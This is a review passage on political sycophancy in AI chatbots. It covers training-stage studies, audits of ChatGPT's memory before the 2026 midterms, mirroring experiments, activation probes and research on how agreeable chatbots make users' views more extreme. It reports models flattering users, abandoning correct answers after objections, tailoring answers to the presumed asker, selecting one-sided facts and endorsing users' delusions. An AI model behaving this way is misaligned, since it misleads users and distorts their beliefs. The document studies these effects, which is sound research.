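The theorems assume unlimited data and perfect optimization. They show that biased ratings can make a model more agreeable, but not how much of real chatbots' agreeableness comes from such ratings.

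### How much comes from preference training?

Earlier work had not settled whether preference training makes models more agreeable. Perez and colleagues studied the question in 2022, but later papers summarize their result differently. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) says Perez and colleagues found that large pretrained models already agreed with users' opinions, and that RLHF neither added to this tendency nor removed it. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) instead says they found evidence that RLHF can make the tendency worse. Sharma and colleagues later found that people and reward models often preferred a well-written sycophantic answer, which encouraged the view that preference training was to blame.

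*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested that view on three small open models whose developers had published a version from each stage of training. In its test on politics, a user describes their background and political beliefs, then asks the model to choose between two positions. The table shows how often the model sided with the user, excluding answers that took no clear side. A neutral model would score 50%.

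| Model | Pretrained | After instruction fine-tuning | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 69.8% | 92.3% | 91.0% | 90.8% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 62.8% | 70.1% | 75.2% | 93.0% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 66.6% | 86.9% | 90.8% | 93.1% |

Yang and colleagues found that preference training raised sycophancy by about 5 points in OLMo 3 and 4 in Tülu 3, and lowered it by about 1 in SmolLM3. OLMo 3's largest rise came in a later stage, which rewards answers a computer can check, such as solutions to maths problems. Across all three of their tests, which also covered factual questions and personal advice, preference training increased sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

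Before any fine-tuning, all three models agreed with the user more than half the time. This could happen without flattery, because a pretrained model predicts how a text will continue, and someone who has just described themselves as a conservative is likely to choose the conservative option.

Blank and colleagues found a much larger effect of preference training in one of the same models, OLMo 3. They asked it factual questions that it could answer correctly, then had the user object. It switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% after.

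The bias that Shapira and colleagues describe doesn't seem to explain this increase. Using a language model as a judge, Blank and colleagues found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of the preferred answers in the training data and 6.4% of the rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was preferred 10.6% of the time.

Blank and colleagues traced most of the increase to the models that wrote the answers. In about half the data, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every preferred answer and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected answer. The large model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the tiny one, and OLMo 3 apparently picked up this tendency from subtle differences across the whole dataset. When the researchers trained on the same pairs with the labels reversed, the rate of giving in fell to 0.6%. A company could therefore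 make its chatbot more sycophantic even if no one rewarded agreement.

The two studies disagree partly because they measured different behaviour. Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of open models and found that deferring to a claim in the question begins in pretraining, while giving up an answer after an objection mostly begins later. Pretrained models largely kept their answers when a user objected without giving a reason, but the released versions abandoned more than half of the answers they held least firmly. Preference training was not always responsible. Tülu 3 gave in most after instruction fine-tuning, and preference training with DPO then made it give in less.

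These results are a poor test of how ordinary users' ratings affect a model. Language models wrote the answers in the preference data for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, and in many cases also judged them. SmolLM3 used data from Tülu 3. Training on millions of users' thumbs-ups could have a larger effect or a different one.

User preferences may also have influenced the stages that Yang and colleagues hold responsible. Much of the fine-tuning data came from leading companies' chatbots, which had already been through preference training. If those chatbots had learned to agree with their users, the open models could have learned to do the same from that data.

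### From false beliefs to politics

Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy as agreeing with something false, but many political questions have no agreed answer. Their covariance theorem doesn't depend on that definition, since g can be any property of an answer. For example, the theorem holds if g is 1 whenever an answer agrees with the user about the minimum wage.

On a factual question, accuracy gives raters a reason to prefer a correction over agreement, and this seems to have been enough on most of the prompts in the experiments. A question about values may have no error to correct, which could make raters more likely to prefer agreement. But the alternative to a partisan answer may be a balanced one, and people often rate balanced answers well. Shapira and colleagues didn't measure reward gaps on political questions, so their 30–40% figure doesn't show which effect is stronger.

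Rewarding agreement also does not inherently push a model left or right, but it can increase mirroring without changing the model's average lean. Suppose half of users are left-wing and half are right-wing, each question reveals the user's side, and the model initially gives left-wing and right-wing answers equally often. With the numbers from the earlier example, after one round of training the model gives left-wing answers to left-wing users 60% of the time and to right-wing users 40% of the time. The average is still 50%, so an audit of the model's overall lean would show no change. After three rounds, the figures are 77% and 23%.

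The model's overall political lean can shift if it can't tell what the user's politics are and more raters come from one side than the other. If 70% of raters are on the left, and all raters choose their own side's answer 60% of the time, the left-wing answer wins 54% of comparisons. One round of training moves the model from 50% to 54% left-wing answers, and three rounds move it to 62%.

The effect of raters' political bias also depends on whether they are rating answers to their own questions. A left-wing user who prefers left-wing answers trains the model to agree with left-wing users, but a paid rater with the same preference who rates answers to a conservative's question trains it to disagree with conservatives. The same bias can therefore lead the model to mirror each user's politics if it comes from users' thumbs-ups, or give it a fixed partisan lean if it comes from a one-sided group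 of paid raters.

Finished models mirror their users a good deal. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on policy dilemmas and found that their answers shifted with what the user disclosed. Some models responded more to a stated opinion and others to a political identity, and sensitivity to one did not reliably predict sensitivity to the other. A model that has learned to agree with stated opinions may therefore respond little to a label such as "Republican", because it would first have to guess the user's opinion from the label.

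## Do chatbots change their political answers to suit the user?

Fu and colleagues tested 13 models with invented users. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy tested ChatGPT in real users' own accounts, just before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Between 31 October and 3 November, it recruited 160 users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. The users told the researchers about their party, ideology and voting plans. The researchers did not share this with ChatGPT, so any information it had about the users' politics came from their accounts.

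A browser extension then sent ChatGPT the same kinds of election questions from each account. Some were about candidates' positions, such as "Where do the Senate candidates in Ohio stand on corporate corruption?" Others were about the effects of tariffs, local election news, or whom to vote for if the cost of living matters most. The extension sent every question twice with memory on and twice with it off.

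Two AI models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated the slant of each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). They received all four answers to a question together, in random order, without being told which were generated with memory.

### How much difference memory made

ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so answers with and without memory would usually differ a little even if memory had no effect. Repeating the questions shows how much of the difference is chance. To use invented numbers, if two answers without memory typically differ by 0.5 points in slant, and an answer with memory differs from one without by 0.6, then memory accounts for 0.1 points. With only one answer per setting, the whole 0.6 would look like an effect of memory.

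In the real data, this extra difference was 0.12 SD, or roughly 0.1 points. It measures how far memory moved the answers but not in which direction. The researchers tested direction separately and found the average shift of 0.10 SD towards the user's own party. If answers to Democrats and Republicans each moved that far towards the user's party, memory would create a gap of about 0.2 SD between them.

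These effects are small. The judges' scale spans six points from end to end, so 0.1 points is less than 2% of its length. An average shift of 0.1 points could mean that every answer moved slightly, or that one in ten moved by a full point and the rest didn't move.

Some answers moved a long way. In one example from the Center for Information Technology Policy, a Democrat in Michigan asked whom to vote for and named protecting democracy as the main concern. The answer scored 0 without memory and −3 with it, and the version with memory recommended the Democratic candidate. A Republican in Ohio asked the same kind of question about prescription drug costs, and the answer scored −1.5 without memory and 0 with it. That answer became more balanced as it moved towards the user's party, so a shift towards the user's side doesn't always make an answer more partisan.

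The judges found that ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only two of its 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Both answers came with memory on, but so did half of all the answers, so this would happen about a quarter of the time even if memory made no difference.

Most of the slant seems to come from what the answers emphasized. The researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone. Memory had its largest effect on questions about news. Answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often, according to the Center for Information Technology Policy, as quoted by Nieman Lab. A user would be unlikely to notice such differences without also seeing the answer without memory.

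The researchers call these results preliminary and warn that the numbers may change as they refine the method. Of the two main findings, the shift towards the user's party has weaker evidence than the extra difference in slant. If memory had no effect, a result at least as strong would turn up by chance less than 5% of the time for the shift, and less than 0.1% of the time for the difference in slant. The audit may also miss some personalization, because ChatGPT can often see a user's full name, approximate location and usage data even with memory off.

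### When the user's politics are in the prompt

Researchers find much larger shifts when they write the political signal into the prompt. *Framing the Narrative* tested ten models on ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, and scored their answers on a five-point scale from one side of each issue to the other.

One test used pairs of questions that were identical except for politically loaded wording, such as "undocumented migrants" in one and "illegal immigrants" in the other. The change in wording moved the average answer by 0.74 points. The seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, supported opposite sides in 16.9% of pairs, and the three closed models did so in 4.2%.

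Another test used questions that contained an assumption, such as that immigration strains public services or that it helps the economy. Answers to the opposing versions differed by 1.14 points on average. This figure is harder to interpret, because a model that discusses pressure on public services when the question mentions it may just be answering the question.

The researchers also placed a short biography of the user before ordinary survey questions. Answers to self-described liberals and conservatives differed by 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and as much as 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. Race, gender, age and education, which only correlate with ideology, had small and inconsistent effects.

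Some models often declined to answer after reading a biography. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave a usable rating only 59% of the time, and it failed more often for conservative users than for liberal ones. The researchers left it out of the comparison of biographies because its results would have covered only the cases in which it gave a usable rating.

### When the user's opinions come up in conversation

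People rarely start a chat by describing their politics. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026), scripted users instead gave their opinions during small talk, without naming a party or ideology. They then asked a question on the same topic and pressed twice for a direct answer. The experiment covered six AI systems and 7,500 conversations, and Timoneda publicly registered the design before collecting the data.

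Each system handled abortion differently. GPT-5.5 usually answered and moved towards the user's side. Gemma 4 almost never took a position. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position with strongly conservative users 35% of the time and hardly ever with anyone else, but its positions did not move towards those users' views. Grok 4.3 moved towards conservative users' views and gave liberals centrist answers.

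Timoneda counted an answer as a refusal if it set out both sides without choosing one. Many readers would call such an answer balanced, so a high refusal rate here doesn't mean that a chatbot was unhelpful. The classification shows which users each chatbot will take a position with, a difference that an average score would hide.

Every system agreed with users about whether pineapple belongs on pizza, a question Timoneda included because nothing was at stake. The systems that held back on abortion could therefore mirror users, and their restraint there probably reflects training or rules specific to political topics. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems kept their position whatever the user believed, while Grok conceded the most to climate sceptics.

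Timoneda also asked about gun control in the abortion conversations, although the users had said nothing about guns. Grok's answers still moved towards the politics implied by the users' views on abortion. With personalization, one strongly expressed opinion might therefore affect answers on many other subjects.

*AI Pandering* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Grok with users played by language models, who discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety without stating their ideology. In 60–90% of conversations, the chatbot's answers moved closer to the user's initial view. Depending on the user's politics, the chatbots also recommended different news sources and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. The effect was strongest for users with extreme views.

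The 60–90% figure is a measure of how often answers moved, while the Princeton audit measured how far they moved, so the two can't be compared directly. A language model playing a committed partisan may also produce partisan statements more consistently than a real person would, which gives the chatbot more to respond to.

### What a chatbot can learn from past conversations

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations in which people had not been asked to talk about politics. For two weeks, 38 US college students asked a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini whatever they normally would, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then gave several models either a student's full conversation history or a short profile summarizing it, similar to the memory in commercial products.

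On questions about personal advice, the profiles made three of the five models more likely to take the user's side. Sycophancy rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more sycophantic even after an artificial conversation unrelated to the user, so some of the increase may come simply from having a long conversation in the prompt.

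In the narrower political test, students read explanations of political topics from Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini, some written with their history and some without, and rated how well each reflected their own views. When asked about the models' descriptions of their politics, 45% said Claude's was at least somewhat accurate, and 71% said the same of GPT 4.1 Mini's.

A model's explanations reflected a student's views more closely, by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale, when it had inferred the student's politics accurately. An inaccurate guess brought no such increase. However, Jain and colleagues did not randomly assign how much a student revealed, and students who talked about politics a lot may also have been quicker to recognize their own views in an explanation.

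Even when a person discusses politics with a chatbot, its memory may store little about their views. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tried to get ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, to save political views to the memory of new accounts. They repeated four short statements, including "I believe abortion should be legal", up to ten times, and ChatGPT saved none of them. It saved a view on abortion only after a discussion of eight messages, but then saved the same user's support for diversity programmes after a single sentence. On another account, it saved nothing after eleven messages in favour of gun rights.

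Once the views were stored, they affected answers to questions on other topics. ChatGPT used the words "economy" and "local" more often with the account that had Republican views, and "democracy" and "global" more often with the one that had Democratic views. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu asked only eight questions and mainly compared the answers by reading them, so their test can't show how large the effect usually is. OpenAI has since changed the memory system, and ChatGPT now draws on past conversations without saving each fact separately.

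### Why stated views have larger effects than memory

In *Framing the Narrative*, the gap between answers to liberals and answers to conservatives was 15–37% of the length of the answer scale. The equivalent gap in the Princeton audit was about 3%, again assuming that answers to both parties moved equally. The comparison is rough because one scale records which survey option a model chose and the other records judges' impressions of a long answer, but the difference is still large.

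Much of the difference between invented and real users probably comes from averaging. Every invented user in an experiment has a clear political identity, while many real accounts may contain only recipes, homework and work emails. If one user in five had told ChatGPT enough to reveal their politics, and memory shifted the answers they received by 0.5 standard deviations (SD) but left everyone else's unchanged, the average shift across all users would be 0.10 SD. The Princeton results are equally consistent with this pattern and with a tiny shift for every user. Researchers would need to look at what each person's memory contained to tell which explanation is right.

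A model also doesn't have to infer a user's politics when the user states them. With memory, it has to find the relevant details among many irrelevant ones, connect them to a political side and apply that to a new question. It may fail at any step.

The type of question also matters. A survey item makes the model choose a position, and when no option is correct, the user's ideology may be the only thing in the prompt that favours one. Someone who asks ChatGPT where two Senate candidates stand on corruption mostly needs facts that are the same for everyone, so the answer can be slanted only by what it includes or puts first.

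Finally, a chatbot may treat a stated identity as an instruction. A person who writes "as a conservative, I want your view" might want a conservative answer or might only be describing their own politics. A detail saved in memory three weeks earlier is much less likely to look like a request.

For these reasons, experiments with stated identities are better evidence of what a model can do than of what it usually does. The Princeton audit is the better guide to what ChatGPT users received in late 2026, at least when their question didn't reveal their politics. But its questions were neutrally worded and the same for everyone, while real users choose their own words and assumptions. In ordinary use, the wording of a question could easily affect the answer more than memory does.

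### Who a model assumes is asking

If a chatbot's answers depend on the user, they may also depend on who seems to be asking, even when the user has revealed nothing about themselves. This is a problem for research on political bias, in which researchers usually give a model a questionnaire, score its answers and treat the result as the model's own position. Most such studies find that models lean left.

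Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested this with three standard questionnaires and six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When asked the questions in the usual way, all six models leaned left. They then repeated many of the questions after one sentence identifying the person asking, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

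Researchers asked each model 500 Pew survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most, then compared its answers with those that supporters of the two parties had given. In a separate test on 30 of the most partisan questions, they asked the models which answer the person asking wanted to hear.

| Who is asking | Questions on which the model's answer was closer to Democrats' | How often the model expected the asker to want the Democratic answer |
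|---|---|---|
| Not stated | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

On most questions, the conservative label moved every model's answers from closer to Democrats' to closer to Republicans'. The progressive label changed the answers much less. The rightward shift was eight times as large as the leftward one, measured by the distance between the models' answers and those of each party's supporters. When the researchers asked the models who was giving them an unlabelled questionnaire, 94% of the replies described a researcher, pollster or academic.

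Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that the usual questionnaire is not neutral, because a model may respond as if the questions came from an academic who expects left-leaning answers, and adjust its answers to suit that person. The measured lean would then be partly the model's default and partly sycophancy towards the presumed researcher.

The experiment leaves little doubt that the models' answers depend on who the user claims to be. The evidence that they were accommodating a presumed academic is weaker. A model that reports which answer the user wants may just be reporting the answer it would give itself. In that case, its guess about the user would be a result of its political lean, not the cause.

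The asymmetry also has a simpler explanation. If a model already sides with Democrats on 75% of questions, that share can rise by at most 25 points but can fall by 75. A rise to 89% covers a little over half of the available distance, and a fall to 30% covers 60%. By this measure, the two labels have similar effects. In *Framing the Narrative*, loaded words and premises produced the opposite asymmetry. They moved answers 0.74 points from the baseline towards the side that liberal biographies favoured, but only 0.23 points towards the other.

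Törnberg and Schimmel argue that the models were not merely following an instruction to sound conservative, though they accept that instruction-following almost certainly explains some of the shift. One of their reasons is that the models that leaned furthest left at first also moved furthest right, with a correlation of 0.80, whereas a model with firm views should have moved less. But a model that starts further left has further to go to reach the same conservative answer, so an instruction could produce the same correlation.

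The most informative check described the questioner without stating any politics. Telling the models that the questioner was a student doing civics homework made practically no difference. Describing the questioner as an "ordinary American" or a retiree moved answers slightly to the right, by less than a tenth as much as describing a conservative Republican did. If the left lean came mainly from the models assuming that an academic was asking, the retiree description should have removed much more of it.

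The models therefore lean left by default with many kinds of people, but this lean isn't fixed. "This model leans left" means that its answers are closer to Democrats' when the user hasn't revealed their politics, and doesn't predict its answers when the user has.

Tailoring answers to the user makes a feedback loop harder to detect from questionnaires alone. If a new version of a chatbot scores further left than the last one, its default answers may have changed, or it may have become more responsive to clues about who is asking. To distinguish these cases, auditors have to ask the same questions while posing as several different users, and report each set of answers separately.

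### How a model represents partisanship

Researchers can also look for political information inside a model. As a language model reads text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) collected the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model with 32 layers, as it read 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. Tam then trained a simple classifier, known as a probe, to predict each author's party from the activations.

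By the 18th layer, a single direction in the activations separated the parties well. The probe would correctly rank a random pair of tweets, one Republican and one Democratic, about 94% of the time. When Tam asked the model which party a tweet's author belonged to, it was right for only 64.4% of tweets. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the model's activations contained more information about partisanship than its answers did.

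Tam next changed the activations along this direction while the model was writing. Shifting them one way made the model continue the phrase "Medicare for All would" with praise for universal coverage, and shifting them the other way made it call the policy a nightmare for taxpayers. The direction therefore affects what the model writes, which the probe alone could not show. Some of the altered text contained invented quotations attributed to real politicians.

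The control was far from precise. Pushing the model either way along the direction produced arguments against repealing Obamacare. With the direction removed, the model described Bernie Sanders neutrally but still gave a conservative argument against Medicare for All. Partisanship is probably spread over more than this one direction, so a company could not make a model neutral just by deleting that direction.

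Tam presents the finding as an explanation of why different users get different answers to the same question, but the experiment supports only part of that explanation. It shows that one small model represents the partisanship of text and that this representation can alter its output, but not that the model forms a representation of the user or that such a representation causes the mirroring found in other studies.

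Tweets by members of Congress are much more openly partisan than most people's messages to a chatbot. The politics of a text can also differ from those of the person who sends it. If a Democrat pasted in a Republican senator's speech and asked for help writing a rebuttal, the probe might well classify the message as Republican because of the speech.

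## Does an agreeable chatbot make users' political views more extreme?

A chatbot that adjusts its political answers to suit a user may in turn change what the user thinks. The most direct evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Participants stated their views on a political issue before and after a short conversation with a chatbot.

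The first experiment divided 1,083 people into four groups, all using GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a "sycophantic" version instructed to validate their views, and another with a "disagreeable" version instructed to question their beliefs and open them up to other perspectives. A third group used GPT-4o without special instructions, and a control group chatted about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, GPT-5 and three new topics: abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third experiment had 1,183 participants and used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini.

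Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that talking to the sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. The disagreeable chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group. These changes are small, but a single brief conversation produced them.

People enjoyed the sycophantic chatbot more and usually chose it over the disagreeable one. They were also more willing to use it again (Batista and Griffiths, 2026, *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*). They considered it unbiased and the disagreeable one highly biased, although both had instructions to take a side. Talking to a sycophantic chatbot also led people to rate themselves further above average on several desirable traits (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that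 they are “better than average”*).

The third experiment tested which part of sycophancy mattered by having some chatbots supply facts while others only validated or disagreed with users. The sycophantic chatbots left people with more extreme attitudes than the disagreeable ones did, but only when the chatbots supplied facts. Enjoyment depended mainly on validation, so a chatbot could be pleasant to talk to without making users' views more extreme, as long as its facts were balanced.

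### Did an ordinary chatbot have the same effect?

The researchers instructed the sycophantic chatbots in these experiments to agree with users, and most people don't give a chatbot such instructions. GPT-4o without special instructions did not significantly increase the extremity of users' views, although the researchers had predicted it would. Iyer takes this to mean that the default model did not behave like a sycophantic one in this experiment.

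The default model may still have had a small effect. With about 270 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect half the size of the sycophantic chatbot's. Ordinary chatbots may also make people's views less extreme. Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) mentions an argument by the *Financial Times*' data editor that chatbots tend to move users towards mainstream consensus and expert judgement.

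### How agreement can raise confidence without adding evidence

Suppose a user is 60% sure that rent control reduces the supply of housing. They tell a chatbot this and ask two questions about it, and both answers support their view. The user treats each answer as independent evidence that is twice as likely to appear if the view is right as if it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, each answer doubles the odds, from 1.5 (60 to 40) to 3 and then to 6, which is a probability of about 86%.

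If the chatbot would have supported whatever the user said, it was just as likely to give those answers whether the view was right or wrong, so the user should still be 60% sure.

Batista and Griffiths worked out what happens if a chatbot draws its examples as if the user's guess were true, and the user updates their beliefs as if the examples came from the real world. An individual user can become increasingly confident, but the average belief across many users doesn't move towards the truth.

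Suppose 100 people are each 60% sure of a view, and 60 of them state it to the chatbot while 40 state the opposite. Two times out of three, the chatbot gives a person a fact that supports what they said, and otherwise a fact against it. About 53 people then hear a fact in favour of the view and become 75% sure of it, while 47 hear a fact against it and drop to 43%. The average is still 60%, but the group has split. After many rounds, about 60 people would be almost certain that the view is right and 40 almost certain that it is wrong, whether or not the view is true.

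Batista and Griffiths tested the idea with a number puzzle. They showed 557 people the sequence 2-4-6 and asked them to guess the rule behind it and say how confident they were. A chatbot running GPT-5.1 then gave them two more sequences, and they could revise their guess after each. The rule was that all three numbers were even. The sequence 8-10-12 would seem to confirm the guess "numbers that go up by two", but 2-8-14 would show that it was wrong.

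| Sequences the chatbot gave | People who found the rule | Average change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen to fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Chosen by GPT-5.1 without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

In a fifth group, the chatbot had instructions to praise the person's thinking but none about which sequences to give, and 11.8% of people in that group found the rule.

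GPT-5.1 with no instruction to agree had much the same effect as the version set up to confirm people's guesses. People became slightly more confident, although nearly all of them were wrong. In the gun control experiment, by contrast, the default model did not significantly affect how extreme people's views were, but the two tasks are very different. In the puzzle, GPT-5.1 may have responded as if its task were to supply examples of the rule the person had proposed, and it was the only source of new evidence. Batista and Griffiths say it is unclear whether the same thing happens with political beliefs, which may be harder to shift.

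### Can a perfectly rational user be misled?

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a user who reasons perfectly from the evidence but doesn't know that the chatbot may be sycophantic. The user starts out undecided on a question with one true answer, such as whether vaccines are safe, and talks to the chatbot for 100 rounds.

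In each round, the user states an opinion and is more likely to state one they believe more strongly. The chatbot has two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth. In an impartial reply, it passes on one of them at random. In a sycophantic reply, it gives whatever claim best supports the opinion the user has just stated, and it may invent that claim.

Each reply shifts the user's odds by a factor of 1.5 towards either the true answer or the false one. If replies favouring the false answer outnumber those favouring the true one by 12, the user becomes more than 99% sure of the false answer. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic delusional spiral. It almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It was significantly more common when a tenth of replies were sycophantic, and it happened in half of the conversations when all replies were sycophantic.

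The researchers then tried two remedies. First, they restricted the chatbot to true facts, though it could still choose which one to mention. This reduced the number of spirals, but they still became more common as sycophancy increased. Second, they simulated a user who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to estimate how often. This also helped, especially when most replies were sycophantic, because the user could detect the pattern and discount it. Moderate sycophancy still misled some users. Combining the remedies did not eliminate the risk. These informed users were more vulnerable to selected facts than to invented ones, probably because selection is harder to detect.

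This is a simulation with no human participants, and its user gets information only from the chatbot, whereas real people also hear from friends, newspapers and political opponents. But the result for selected facts fits the third experiment by Rathje and colleagues, in which one-sided facts were what made attitudes more extreme. It is also relevant to the Princeton audit of ChatGPT, where most of the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasized. Even if a company removed every false statement from its chatbot's political answers, the chatbot could still make users' views more extreme through the facts it selects.

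### One-sided questions

The questions users ask can also lead to one-sided answers. People tend to prefer information that fits their existing views, which psychologists call selective exposure, and researchers have long worried that search engines and social media make this tendency worse.

In an early chatbot experiment, reported in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) asked 115 people to research universal healthcare, federal funding for sanctuary cities or student debt relief, and then write a short essay. Each person used a conventional search engine, a chatbot based on GPT-4, or the same chatbot with links to its sources. All three drew on the same balanced collection of 47 documents.

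For each person, the researchers took the share of queries that supported the person's existing view and subtracted the share that went against it. The difference averaged 1.5 percentage points for the search engine, 15.0 for the chatbot without links and 16.2 for the one with links. Each person made only three or four queries, so the gap between the chatbots and the search engine is about half a query per person.

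These queries didn't detectably change people's stated attitudes in any group, and their essays were equally one-sided whichever system they had used. But when people later read two new articles, one on each side, chatbot users favoured the side they already agreed with more strongly than search engine users did. Chatbot users' agreement with the two articles differed by about 1.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.8 for search engine users.

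Sharma and colleagues then gave 213 people chatbots that were neutral, shared their opinion or opposed it. Those whose chatbot shared their opinion asked more one-sided questions. This is a small feedback loop within one conversation, since one-sided answers encourage one-sided questions. The chatbots in the first experiment were told to stay neutral, which may be why people's stated opinions didn't change. A more agreeable chatbot might answer a one-sided question with one-sided facts.

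### Influence in both directions

Over a long conversation, a chatbot and its user influence each other. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, proposed that this can lead to "bidirectional belief amplification", in which each side reinforces the other. The title refers to a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. They were writing about mental illness, and they describe many aspects of the proposal as speculative.

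In a simulated test, GPT-4o-mini played both the user and the chatbot in 300 conversations. The simulated user had noticed that colleagues hadn't invited them to lunch and wondered if it was deliberate. A paranoid message from either side predicted more paranoia in the other's next message, with a coefficient of 0.45 from user to chatbot and 0.37 from chatbot to user.

Multiplying these coefficients gives a loop gain of about 0.17 per exchange, so an initial rise in paranoia would grow by about a fifth and then level off. This calculation leaves out each side's tendency to continue as before, which would make the rise larger and longer-lasting. GPT-4o-mini played both roles, and a real person might respond quite differently.

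In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in real conversations. They analysed 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. Many of these people believed the chatbot was sentient. A language model assessed each message and labelled 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion.

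A statistical model in which users and chatbots influenced each other fitted the logs much better than one in which chatbots had no influence on users. Users had a strong immediate influence on the chatbot, but this influence faded quickly. The chatbot's influence on users was weaker at first but lasted longer. The largest influence overall was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones, so once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so.

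These results show that one side's messages help predict the other's, which is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide. For instance, a user's worsening condition could affect both sides of the conversation. Mehta and colleagues point out that an experiment would have been unethical because it would have meant trying to cause delusions.

The participants were also far from typical, since many came from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. Unlike delusions, political opinions have many supporters and many critics, so a user has more chances to hear from both outside the chat. The logs are therefore evidence that two-way reinforcement is plausible in long conversations, but they can't be used to estimate how often it happens with politics.

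### More partisan but less hostile?

Ideological polarization means that political groups' positions on issues move further apart, and affective polarization means that the groups come to dislike each other more. The two often rise together, but a chatbot could affect them differently by giving people partisan arguments in polite language.

Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, looked for this on r/politics, the largest political forum on Reddit. They analysed 6.9 million posts and comments from the three months before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, and from the same months a year earlier. They scored each comment's slant from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by comparing its phrases with those that Democrats and Republicans used in Congress.

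After ChatGPT's release, comments by liberal authors moved about 0.003 to the left and those by conservative authors about 0.003 to the right, compared with the previous year. The scores are so close together that a shift of this size would move a typical comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. Comments also became slightly less hostile and less toxic.

The researchers attribute the ideological shift to sycophancy. Replies that looked AI-assisted moved towards the position of the post they were answering. This made replies to political allies more partisan and replies to opponents more moderate, but the effect on replies to allies was stronger.

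This explanation is doubtful because Wang and colleagues couldn't observe who used ChatGPT. They relied instead on signs such as a comment's length and an AI-text detector's score. The detector gave the average comment only a 29% chance of being human-written, even though three of the four three-month periods were before ChatGPT's release.

The way the study sorted commenters could also have produced some or all of the ideological shift. It labelled people liberal or conservative from comments posted between June and the start of December 2021, which includes the "before" period of the comparison year. Someone who happened to use a few liberal phrases that autumn would count as a liberal, then probably look more moderate over the winter. This drift would not appear in 2022, because the labels were a year old by then. Subtracting the 2021 change from the 2022 change would therefore make both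 sides seem to become more extreme after ChatGPT's release, even if nobody had changed how they wrote.

This distortion would be greatest for people who rarely post, because their labels depend on only a few comments. Wang and colleagues found the largest shift in this group. They repeated the analysis with earlier dates in place of ChatGPT's release and found no similar polarization, but changing the date also changes how the periods overlap with the months used to sort people.

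This problem doesn't affect the decline in hostility, because the researchers didn't sort authors by how hostile they were. The decline also appeared in comments that looked human-written. Still, both findings concern what people posted. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, someone can post a more partisan or more polite comment without their beliefs or feelings changing.

*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) suggests that the effect of agreement depends on which party the chatbot appears to support. In its experiment, Americans talked to chatbots that presented themselves as supporters of either party and either agreed or disagreed with them on an issue. Affective polarization fell when the chatbot defied expectations, such as when one that supported the participant's own party disagreed with them. In that case, it fell mainly because participants felt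 less warmly towards their own party.

### Short conversations and people with firm views

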